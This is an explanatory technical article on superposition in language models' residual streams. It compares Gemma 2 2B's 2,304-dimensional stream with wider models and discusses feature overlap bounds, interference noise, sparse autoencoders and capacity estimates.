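# Superposition in a 2,304-Dimensional Residual Stream and in Wider Language Models

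## What does it mean for features to be crowded in a residual stream?

Superposition is when a neural network represents more features, or properties, in a vector than the vector has dimensions. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), a language model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, think that many of the features a model represents correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. The list has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that Google DeepMind released in 2024 and that interpretability researchers use heavily. In some larger open models it has 7,168 or 16,384. If a model represents far more than 2,304 features in a vector of that size, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring one feature then picks up traces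 of others. Whether a narrower vector makes this worse depends on what one measures, because "crowding" can mean at least three things.

### The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. The Gemma Team's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the 2B model 26 layers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. The model first looks the token up in a table and copies out a row of 2,304 numbers, the token's embedding. Every layer then makes two additions to that row. An attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms what the row holds at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

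$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and its length is the model's width, $d$. (Gemma 2 also rescales the vector on the way into and out of each sublayer. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of the notation because most of it folds into the neighbouring weight matrices.)

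After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and 52 updates, two from each layer, all in the same 2,304 coordinates. Each MLP has a feed-forward dimension of 18,432, much larger than the stream's, but must write its output back to the stream as 2,304 numbers. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the stream as the bottleneck between earlier and later layers. They conjecture that this is why even small errors in the stream hurt the model's predictions, while fairly large errors in one sublayer's output do little harm.

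The embedding table alone places 256,128 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, about 111 per dimension. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, points out that embeddings and features occupy the same $d$-dimensional space and draw on the same supply of nearly perpendicular directions, but warns that embeddings may be unrepresentative in models that, like Gemma 2, use one table for both input and output. Many directions can share a small space without trouble as long as few are in use at once. At the entrance to the first layer, for example, each stream holds exactly one embedding, so it has nothing to interfere with.

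### Directions, coordinates and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. The linear representation hypothesis gives each feature a direction $w_i$ in the stream, so that the stream is roughly a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at this token. A later layer can then read the feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with a suitable direction. In favour of the hypothesis, Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes (simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors) and of steering, in which adding a direction to the stream changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. They also list counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful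 approximation in some settings. Everything about width in what follows leans on it. Without directions there is no overlap to measure.

In a two-dimensional space, suppose the feature "French" lies along the first axis and "dog" along the second, so each coordinate responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves "French" to (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" to (−0.71, 0.71). A token with French at strength 3 and dog at strength 1 then produces the vector (1.41, 2.83). Both coordinates now respond to both features, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would call each of them polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. The dot product of the vector with the French direction is still 3, and with the dog direction it is still 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to show that polysemanticity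 depends on the choice of coordinates, while the angles between feature directions do not.

Features in the residual stream usually don't line up with its coordinates. Inside an MLP, the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the individual units meaningful axes (a privileged basis). No such operation singles out a coordinate of the stream, so features can lie along any directions. We should therefore expect polysemantic coordinates, which respond to several features, in a stream of 2,304 dimensions and equally in one of 16,384, and finding them is not evidence of crowding.

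Even for neurons, where the axes matter, polysemanticity is weak evidence of superposition. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply $x$ by $y$. The natural method uses $x+y$ and $x-y$, so each neuron responds to both inputs even though the problem has only two dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis that is not yet established.

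Superposition proper requires more feature directions than dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. If three unit-length directions are 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −½. Features that take only positive values can then be read using ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative results to zero.

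| Active features (each at strength 1) | Dot products with the three directions | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 (correct) |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 (right pair, half strength) |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 (everything lost) |

In the last row, the three directions cancel. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder of any kind could distinguish the result from a token with no features. The errors in the lower two rows are interference.

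Shi and colleagues count a set of features as in superposition only if each direction overlaps with another in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Whether a set qualifies therefore depends on which decoders are allowed. Their smallest example stores two features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently on with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, so it fails only when both are on, with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ it accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for half, no matter how rare the features are.

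An MLP applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity to the stream, so it is more like the ReLU decoder than the linear one. If a linear probe for a feature does poorly on Gemma 2 2B, the feature may be absent, or the model may store it in a form that its MLPs could still read.

### Three quantities behind "pressure"

Superposition pressure is the extent to which the number of features a model has use for exceeds the number its width can hold with little interference. It depends partly on the data and the task. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical environment with ten million features and a model of width 10,000 that represents only ten of them. That model is under no superposition pressure. Width alone therefore doesn't determine the pressure, which also depends on how much the model represents. The room that a given width provides can itself be measured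 in three ways, which the example of three directions in a plane helps to distinguish.

Features per dimension, $n/d$, is the number of represented features divided by width. In the plane it is 1.5. Overlap is the size of the dot products between unit-length feature directions, which here is ½ in absolute value for every pair. Active features relative to width, $k/d$, is the number of features present at one token divided by width. All three rows of the table above have the same $n/d$ and the same overlap, but as $k$ rises from one to three, recovery goes from perfect to impossible.

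These numbers need not rise or fall together when a model gets wider. The following models are invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy. The overlap column gives the typical value for random directions, which is $1/\sqrt{d}$ regardless of how many directions there are.

| Invented model | $d$ | $n$ | $k$ | $n/d$ | Typical overlap | $k/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2,304 | 23,040 | 50 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
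| Twice as wide, same features | 4,608 | 23,040 | 50 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Twice as wide, four times the features | 4,608 | 92,160 | 50 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| As above, with three times as many active | 4,608 | 92,160 | 150 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

If only the width changes, all three numbers fall and the wider model is less crowded in every sense. People usually have this comparison in mind, but it is rarely available because a wider model usually also has more parameters and may represent more of the world. If the feature count grows faster than the width, the wider model is more crowded when measured by features per dimension but less crowded when measured by angles. In the last row, the wider model also represents more properties of each token. Its features overlap less than the narrow model's, but more of them are active at once, which could make any one feature noisier to read.

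Trained directions are also learned rather than random, and some of their overlap is useful or harmless. A model may place French and Spanish close together because they call for similar predictions. Two features that never occur at the same token can overlap heavily without interfering. An average angle over all pairs mixes these cases with the harmful ones.

### Estimating features with a sparse autoencoder

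Only $d$ in those ratios is given in a configuration file. Nobody has a list of Gemma 2 2B's features, so researchers have to estimate $n$ and $k$, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate, small network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Lieberum and colleagues trained hundreds of them on the Gemma 2 models. Such an SAE processes a vector $x$ from the 2B model's residual stream as follows.

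1. It encodes. A matrix multiplication and an added bias turn the 2,304 numbers of $x$ into $M$ numbers, one for each entry, or latent, in the SAE's learned list. In the smallest of these dictionaries $M$ is 16,384.
2. It keeps a few latents. Each latent has its own learned threshold. A value below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it passes unchanged, a rule known as JumpReLU. The average number of latents that survive at a token is the SAE's L0.
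3. It decodes. Every latent $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the stream. The SAE multiplies each surviving value $a_i$ by its direction and adds up the results, with a constant vector $b$: $\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i v_i + b$.
4. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the chosen latents leave unexplained.

Training adjusts the whole network to minimise

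$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_0$ is the number of surviving latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. A high price gives a short description with a large error, and a low price gives a long one with a small error. Lieberum and colleagues report the error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average vector. Their main test, though, is to put $\hat{x}$ back into the running model in place of $x$ and measure how much worse it predicts text.

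The threshold serves the same purpose as the ReLU in the plane. A latent whose direction overlaps slightly with several active features gets a small positive value from them even when its own feature is absent, and the threshold removes that value. The threshold can also remove a feature that is present but weak, in which case the SAE either leaves it in the reconstruction error or approximates it with other latents.

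Neither $M$ nor L0 counts the model's own features. Lieberum and colleagues call an entry in the SAE's dictionary a "latent" to distinguish it from the features that the model is hypothesized to have. Researchers choose $M$ before training the SAE, so they also set the ratio $M/d$, and a larger dictionary on Gemma 2 2B does not show that the model holds more features. L0 also depends on the researchers' choices because it changes with $\lambda$.

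Interpretable latents are also weaker evidence than they look. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. These doubts apply to estimates of $n$ for any model, narrow or wide.

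### How wide are other models?

The width, at least, is published for open models. The Gemma figures in the table below come from *Gemma 2*. DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the widths of the two V4 models, and a third-party breakdown titled *DeepSeek V4* lists V4-Pro as reusing the backbone shape of DeepSeek V3, the line that includes V3.2. The model card *Kimi K3* and the configuration values that SemiAnalysis quotes both give a width of 7,168 for Moonshot AI's newest model. The widths for Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B are the commonly cited ones.

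| Model | Total parameters | Width $d$ | Relative to Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 billion | 2,048 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2,304 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 2,880 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 3,584 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4,096 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 4,608 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 7,168 | 3.1 |
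| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 7,168 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 7,168 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 7,168 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 | 7.1 |

Width follows size only loosely. Kimi K3 has about a thousand times the parameters of Gemma 2 2B, but its stream is only 3.1 times as wide. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the parameter count nearly tripled and the number of layers rose from 61 to 93, while the width stayed the same. Qwen3-Next-80B has about thirty times the parameters of Gemma 2 2B but a narrower stream. Like gpt-oss-120b, it keeps most of its parameters in specialised subnetworks, only a few of which run at each token. Most pairs of models in this table differ much more in size than in width.

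The word "width" has also become ambiguous in the newest models. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single stream with four parallel ones, a design called hyper-connections, so V4-Pro carries 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers per token between layers. Each sublayer still takes in only 7,168 numbers, a weighted blend of the four streams, with weights that the model computes from the streams' current contents. The sublayer's output is then added back to the four streams in varying proportions. The extra streams provide more storage, but how well features can be distinguished in a sublayer's input still depends on 7,168 dimensions. If two streams held different features along the same direction, blending them would merge the features, unless the weights happened to suppress one stream. The width to compare with Gemma's 2,304 is therefore 7,168 for overlap in a sublayer's input, though it might be 28,672 for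 storage between layers.

Kimi K3 departs from the simple sum in another way. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes its layers as reading earlier layers' residual streams through an attention score. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature from layer 3 that matters in layer 20 has to persist in the running total, alongside everything the layers in between have added. A model that can read an earlier state may have less need to keep every feature in the current one, so its features would be less crowded at the same width.

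Some open models are known to be much wider than Gemma 2 2B. Most of these are about three times as wide, and Llama 3.1 405B is about seven times as wide. It is a guess that closed frontier models are also much wider, because their developers generally do not publish widths. OpenAI published a width of 12,288 for GPT-3 in 2020, but a figure that old is a poor guide to its current models, especially since the largest open models of 2026 have stayed at 7,168.

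## How many feature directions fit in 2,304 dimensions, and how much do they interfere?

The number of feature directions that fit in a given width depends on how much overlap we tolerate. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, at most 2,304 directions can all be perpendicular, but millions or even trillions fit if we allow small overlaps. Random directions are a useful baseline because we can predict their overlaps from the width $d$ and the number of directions $n$ alone. They also let us vary the width, the number of stored features and the number of active features separately, which trained models rarely allow.

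### The typical overlap

If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit-length directions lies along the first axis, their overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between them, equals the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The overlap therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, the typical size is 1/48, or 0.021, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees. At a width of 7,168 it is 0.012, and at 16,384 it is 0.008.

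One might hope that a careful arrangement would do much better than chance. On average it can't, once there are many more directions than dimensions. As Shi and colleagues explain, the reason is a short argument about the table of all $n \times n$ dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. Because the directions live in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ of those eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is therefore at least $n^2/d$. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

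$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this quantity, a result known as the Welch bound. For a million directions in 2,304 dimensions, the square root is 0.0208, the same as the random value to three digits. With only ten directions per dimension, it is about 5% below the random value. The average overlap therefore barely depends on the number of stored features, staying close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ from ten features per dimension to ten thousand.

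However, a model can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions. A probe for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction still reads "cat" perfectly. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and the other features' storage directions, so two storage directions can be close together without harm.

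This freedom runs out when features outnumber dimensions, because no probe can be perpendicular to everything else. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the floor above also holds for separately chosen probes, provided each probe responds with strength 1 to its own feature. (Without that condition one could make the interference look small by shrinking every reading, signal included.)

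### The closest neighbour

A typical overlap of 0.021 leaves room for unlucky pairs. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. A given direction therefore has about $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ neighbours beyond $t$, and setting that number to one gives the overlap with its closest neighbour,

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

| Width $d$ | Typical overlap | Closest neighbour among a million | Among a billion | Among 10 trillion |
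|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.021 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 7,168 | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

Going from a million directions to ten trillion, about one for every token in a large training corpus, raises the closest-neighbour overlap by less than half. Roughly tripling the width lowers it by more than 40%. This overlap depends only on the ratio of $\ln n$ to $d$, so a stream three times as wide can hold $n^3$ directions at the same overlap as $n$ directions in the narrower one. A model of width 7,168 would have to store several billion billion directions to match the closest-neighbour overlap of a million in Gemma 2 2B. A wider model could easily have more features per dimension than Gemma 2 2B, but its features are unlikely to have closer neighbours by chance.

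*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide how many features to include in its benchmark, which generates vectors from known features to test whether an SAE finds them. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Under the exact probability distribution for random directions, a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The appendix also gives an approximation, $\sqrt{\ln n/d}$, which omits a factor of 2 and would give 0.11. The corrected formula, $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$, gives 0.16, slightly above the exact figure.

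Ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions have a closest-neighbour overlap of about 0.09, compared with 0.17 for 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, ten trillion directions would have an overlap of 0.16. A small synthetic test with a few thousand features can therefore have a higher closest-neighbour overlap than any plausible language model.

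*SynthSAEBench* likens its overlap to that of a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, "roughly the size of Gemma-2-2b". Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, while the earlier Gemma 2B has 2,048. In 2,304 dimensions, a billion directions have a closest-neighbour overlap of 0.13. Some open models are wider than Llama 3.1 70B, which has 8,192 dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B is twice as wide, and the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives NVIDIA's model 18,432, eight times the width of Gemma 2 2B.

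### Noise from the features that are active together

Stored features do no harm while they are inactive. To see what the active ones do, suppose a model reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's own direction. The result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term, the feature's own strength, is the signal, and the sum is interference. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1 and the directions are random, the sum has $k$ terms, each with mean zero and variance $1/d$. Their signs are unrelated, so they partly cancel and their variances add. The noise on the reading is then about

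$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

The essay *some costs of superposition* compares this accumulation to a random walk, but it assigns each pair of features an overlap of $\sqrt{8\ln n/d}$, which is a worst-case bound. For a million features in 2,304 dimensions, that overlap is 0.22, ten times the typical value.

The noise, $\sqrt{k/d}$, depends on the number of active features $k$ and the width $d$, not on the number of stored features. With 100 active features, a round number chosen for illustration, the noise is 0.21 at Gemma 2 2B's width, 0.12 at 7,168 and 0.08 at 16,384. Unequal strengths change the calculation, because each feature adds to the noise variance in proportion to the square of its strength. One feature of strength 10 adds as much noise as a hundred of strength 1.

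Noise of 0.21 on a signal of 1 is usually tolerable for a single feature, but it becomes a problem when a very large number of absent features must be rejected. Suppose a model stores a million features, 100 of them are active, and a feature counts as present whenever its reading exceeds ½. The following figures assume the noise is normally distributed.

| Width $d$ | Noise on one reading | Absent features that read as present | Active features missed |
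|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.21 | about 8,200 | about 1 of 100 |
| 7,168 | 0.12 | about 12 | almost never any |
| 16,384 | 0.08 | almost never any | almost never any |

The rows differ only in width, which has a large effect. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false alarms in 2,304 dimensions to about 60, but the model then misses around 17 of the 100 features that are present.

These numbers overstate the interference in trained models, where neither the directions nor the sets of active features are random. *SynthSAEBench* offers a partial check. Its vectors have 768 dimensions, and its default setting for SAEs is 25 active latents. If about 25 features are active, the noise is 0.18, close to the 0.21 above. Linear probes trained on the benchmark's 4,096 most frequent features still reached an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAE scored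 about 0.88. Unlike a reading along the feature's own direction, a trained probe can tilt away from the features that most often interfere with it. The probe test excluded rarer features, for which false alarms matter more.

A wider stream also loses its advantage if proportionally more features are active in it. At 7,168 dimensions, 311 active features produce the same noise as 100 in Gemma 2 2B, and at 16,384 dimensions, 711 do.

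Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the rigorous version of this argument. For random directions, a fixed set of $k$ active features with strengths of at most 1, and no other noise, every one of the $n$ readings is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

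With an error limit of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, a model that stores a million features can have up to 15 active at once in 2,304 dimensions, 46 in 7,168 and 107 in 16,384. With a billion stored features, the limits fall only to 11, 34 and 78. The required width grows in proportion to the number of active features, $k$, but only logarithmically with the number stored, $n$. At a fixed threshold, a thousand times as many stored features produce a thousand times as many false alarms, but a modest increase in width suppresses them again. These limits come from a condition that is sufficient but not necessary, so somewhat more active features may work in practice. In Vompa's simulations, at widths from 64 to 512, a normal approximation came close to the observed failure rates where failures were rare.

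A small network trained end to end shows the same dependence on $k$. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the width above which every feature is represented rises with the average number of active features.

Vompa's guarantee covers a typical set of active features. Requiring accurate readings for every possible set is much stricter. Some feature may overlap with 100 others with the same sign, and if exactly those 100 are active, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. The simplest way to prevent this, which Garg and colleagues use in their construction, is to keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. For $k = 100$ active features and an allowed error of $\varepsilon = ½$, the limit is 0.005. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among a million directions in 2,304 dimensions is at least 0.021, so no arrangement can meet that limit. Even a perfect arrangement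 would need about 40,000 dimensions. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other linear scheme can do much better.

| What the model must recover | How it reads | How the required width grows |
|---|---|---|
| A typical set of $k$ active features | One linear step | $k \log n$ |
| Every possible set of $k$ | One linear step | about $k^2 \log n$ |
| Every possible set of $k$ | A nonlinear search for the sparsest explanation | $k \log(n/k)$ |

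The last row comes from compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Its decoder finds the combination of features with the smallest total strength that exactly reproduces the vector. The number of dimensions this requires is about $k\ln(n/k)$ times a constant factor. For $k=100$ and a million features, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 900, so 2,304 dimensions are enough, at least in order of magnitude.

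A single MLP neuron cannot run such a search. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to yes-or-no features read by a linear step followed by an activation function, and the bound barely changes. Several layers together might manage the search, since transformers can in principle decode iteratively, as Vompa notes. Gemma 2 2B could then store features too densely for any one-step reading to separate. Ordinary SAEs also encode in one step, so they would have trouble with those features too.

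It is an empirical question which of the first two rows describes language. Features in text don't occur in random sets; "Christmas" and "December", for example, often occur together. If their directions overlap positively, each feature increases the reading of the other. This helps when both are present, but it is misleading when only one is, as in a text about Christmas in July.

### Guha's estimate of capacity

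All of this assumes a tolerance for overlap without establishing what tolerance real models have. Guha tries to measure it and to calculate from it how many directions are available in each model.

Guha computes the cosine between the embeddings of every pair of tokens in a model's vocabulary. In many models, most of these values cluster around zero, with a longer tail on the positive side. The tail contains variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and to a lesser degree related words such as "cat" and "dog". Guha uses the mean plus two standard deviations as the threshold between accidental and meaningful similarity, and takes that value as the model's accepted overlap, $\varepsilon$. He calls this choice a heuristic, and hypothesizes that it extends from embeddings to features because MLP and attention weights act on both through the same dot products.

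The conversion starts from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the standard argument for superposition's large capacity. The lemma shows that one can project any $n$ points into $d \geq C\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions and nearly preserve the distances between them. Applied to $n$ perpendicular directions, it yields $n$ nearly perpendicular ones, so that a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least

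$$n = e^{d\varepsilon^2/C}$$

directions with overlaps no larger than $\varepsilon$. The count grows exponentially with width at a fixed tolerance. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, traces the same problem through pure mathematics and coding theory, where such sets go by the name of spherical codes.

For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a score of 0.0645, Guha finds that the formula gives 8 directions with the best proven constant, $C=8$. He then generated sets of random vectors, recorded the largest overlap in each set, and kept the best of 1,000 trials. From these he fitted $C \approx 3.03$, which raises the count to 277. The model has 32,000 token embeddings, far more than 277, so he concludes that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance.

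To find out how efficiently vectors can be packed, he adjusted sets of 2,000 to 32,000 of them by gradient descent, penalising the largest overlaps, at widths from 32 to 4,096. The old formula fitted the results very badly, with an average error of 975%. Replacing $\ln n$ with $\ln(n/d)$ cut the error to about 8%:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln(n/d)}{d}}, \qquad n \leq d\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/C}, \qquad C \approx 1.29.$$

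Guha's table of models uses a version with four fitted parameters, which gives Llama 2 7B a capacity of 40 million directions. The table below adds the score that random directions would get at each width. Their cosine similarities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so they score $2/\sqrt{d}$.

| Model | Width $d$ | Guha's score $\varepsilon$ | Random directions | Guha's capacity |
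|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2,048 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 2 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.351 | 0.042 | indeterminate |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | indeterminate |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.033 | indeterminate |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 48 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 1.2 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 15 billion |
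| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 million billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 122 billion |

Guha divides the models into those with scores above 0.2 and those with scores of 0.1 or less, with none in between. He gives no capacity estimate for the higher-scoring models because their embeddings are not close to perpendicular and the formula would give absurdly large numbers. Gemma 2 2B is in this group, with a score of 0.35 against 0.09 for Gemma 2 27B, but that difference does not prove that the narrower model is badly crowded.

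The score doesn't support that conclusion. It includes the average cosine, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.9 in the high-scoring models. An average that high can arise if all the embeddings share a component, like a constant added to every row. This makes every pair look similar without making any two tokens harder to tell apart. Most of the high-scoring models also use one table for input and output, a confound unrelated to width. Qwen3-Next-80B is narrower than Gemma 2 2B but scores 0.074. "Indeterminate" means the method has no result for Gemma 2 2B.

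A more basic problem with the argument about training is that it enters a two-standard-deviation threshold into the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula, which concerns the largest overlap of any pair. Some pairs exceed that threshold by construction. The 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B form 512 million pairs, and if their cosines followed a bell curve, about 12 million pairs would lie above it. Variants like "cat" and "cats" make the real upper tail longer. The formula therefore predicts far too few vectors, whether or not training has arranged them well.

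Random vectors show the mismatch. At a width of 4,096 they score 0.031 on Guha's measure, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. That is half the score of Llama 2 7B, so by this measure the model's trained embeddings are less well separated than random vectors, and the same is true of every model in his table. The lemma guarantees a minimum number of directions, not a maximum. Neither 8 nor 277 is a limit, because the space has room for 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions.

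The capacity estimates share these problems and have others. A higher embedding score means more overlap and, in the formula, more capacity. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width and nearly the same size, but their estimated capacities differ by a factor of almost 200 million because one scores 0.100 and the other 0.044. Guha acknowledges that this makes the absolute values unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. For Llama 2 7B, his one-parameter formula gives about 2 billion directions and his four-parameter formula gives 40 million, though he fitted both to the same data. He recommends using capacity only to compare models, but the results for the two 70B models suggest that even these comparisons mostly reflect the embedding score.

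Guha also observes that, among the low-scoring models, wider ones tend to have lower scores, and suggests that large models may favour reliable retrieval over raw capacity. Part of that trend arises because overlaps between random directions shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Qwen3-Next-80B's score is 1.7 times the random value at its width, while Llama 3.1 405B's is 3.1 times the random value at its width. Llama, the wider model, therefore has embeddings that overlap less in absolute terms but depart further from randomness. Guha notes that width, model size and training data all differ between these models, so the table can't separate their effects.

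### Can a good arrangement beat a random one?

Guha's packing experiment does not depend on his embedding scores, and it seems to contradict *SynthSAEBench*, which concludes in an appendix that optimally placed directions do essentially no better than random ones. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, Guha's fits give a largest overlap of 0.025 when the vectors are optimised, well below the 0.088 for random vectors.

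Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Guha records the largest overlap between any two directions in the set, which gradient descent can reduce by moving the few worst pairs apart. *SynthSAEBench* averages each direction's overlap with its closest neighbour, which is smaller than the largest overlap even before optimization. The 32,000 random vectors have a typical closest-neighbour overlap of about 0.07.

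The two calculations also cover different amounts of crowding. Guha's experiment has 7.8 vectors per dimension at its widest setting and at most 250 at any setting, which leaves considerable room to arrange the vectors so that they overlap less. *SynthSAEBench* considers up to ten trillion features, or billions per dimension, where each direction has close neighbors on all sides. Guha's formula also shows the benefit of arrangement shrinking. For a billion directions in 2,304 dimensions, the advantage over random vectors falls from a factor of 3.4 to about 1.9, and that figure already extrapolates far beyond his data. Arrangement could reduce Gemma 2 2B's worst overlaps considerably if the model stores tens of thousands of features, but the spherical-packing argument implies there is little to gain if it stores billions.

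Either way, reducing the overlap between the worst pairs does little to reduce the noise on an ordinary reading. That noise depends on the mean squared overlap, which cannot fall below the floor derived at the start. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, even a perfect arrangement could lower the noise from a random set of active features by only about 7%.

Dictionaries learned from trained models don't reach that floor. Borobia and colleagues computed the lowest mean squared interference that any linear readout could achieve for each of 40 released matrices (24 SAE decoders and 16 MLP output matrices, with widths from 576 to 4,096). Random matrices of the same shape were within 0.05% of the theoretical floor. All 40 released matrices had more interference than their random counterparts, by about 0.5% to 20%. SAEs trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model were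 within 0.7% of the floor, so most of the excess reflects what the model had learned rather than how researchers fit SAEs.

The measurement is evidence against the idea that training spreads directions more evenly than chance, though SAE latents may not be the model's own features. It also counts every pair equally, regardless of how often the two features are active together. A model can still have less interference than random directions would if its larger overlaps are between features that are rarely active together.

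## When width is scarce, does a network pack features more tightly or drop some?

With random directions, whoever sets up the calculation chooses how many features to store, and the width then determines how much they interfere. A network in training can also limit interference by dropping features. In small networks whose features researchers know in advance, a trained network stores more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs. Below a certain width, however, it stores only some of them, and narrowing it further removes features without packing the rest more tightly.

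### A toy model with known features

Most of this evidence comes from a single design. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass $n$ feature strengths through a vector of only $d$ numbers and then recover them. They invented the features, so they knew exactly what there was to store. Each strength $x_i$ is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

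$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

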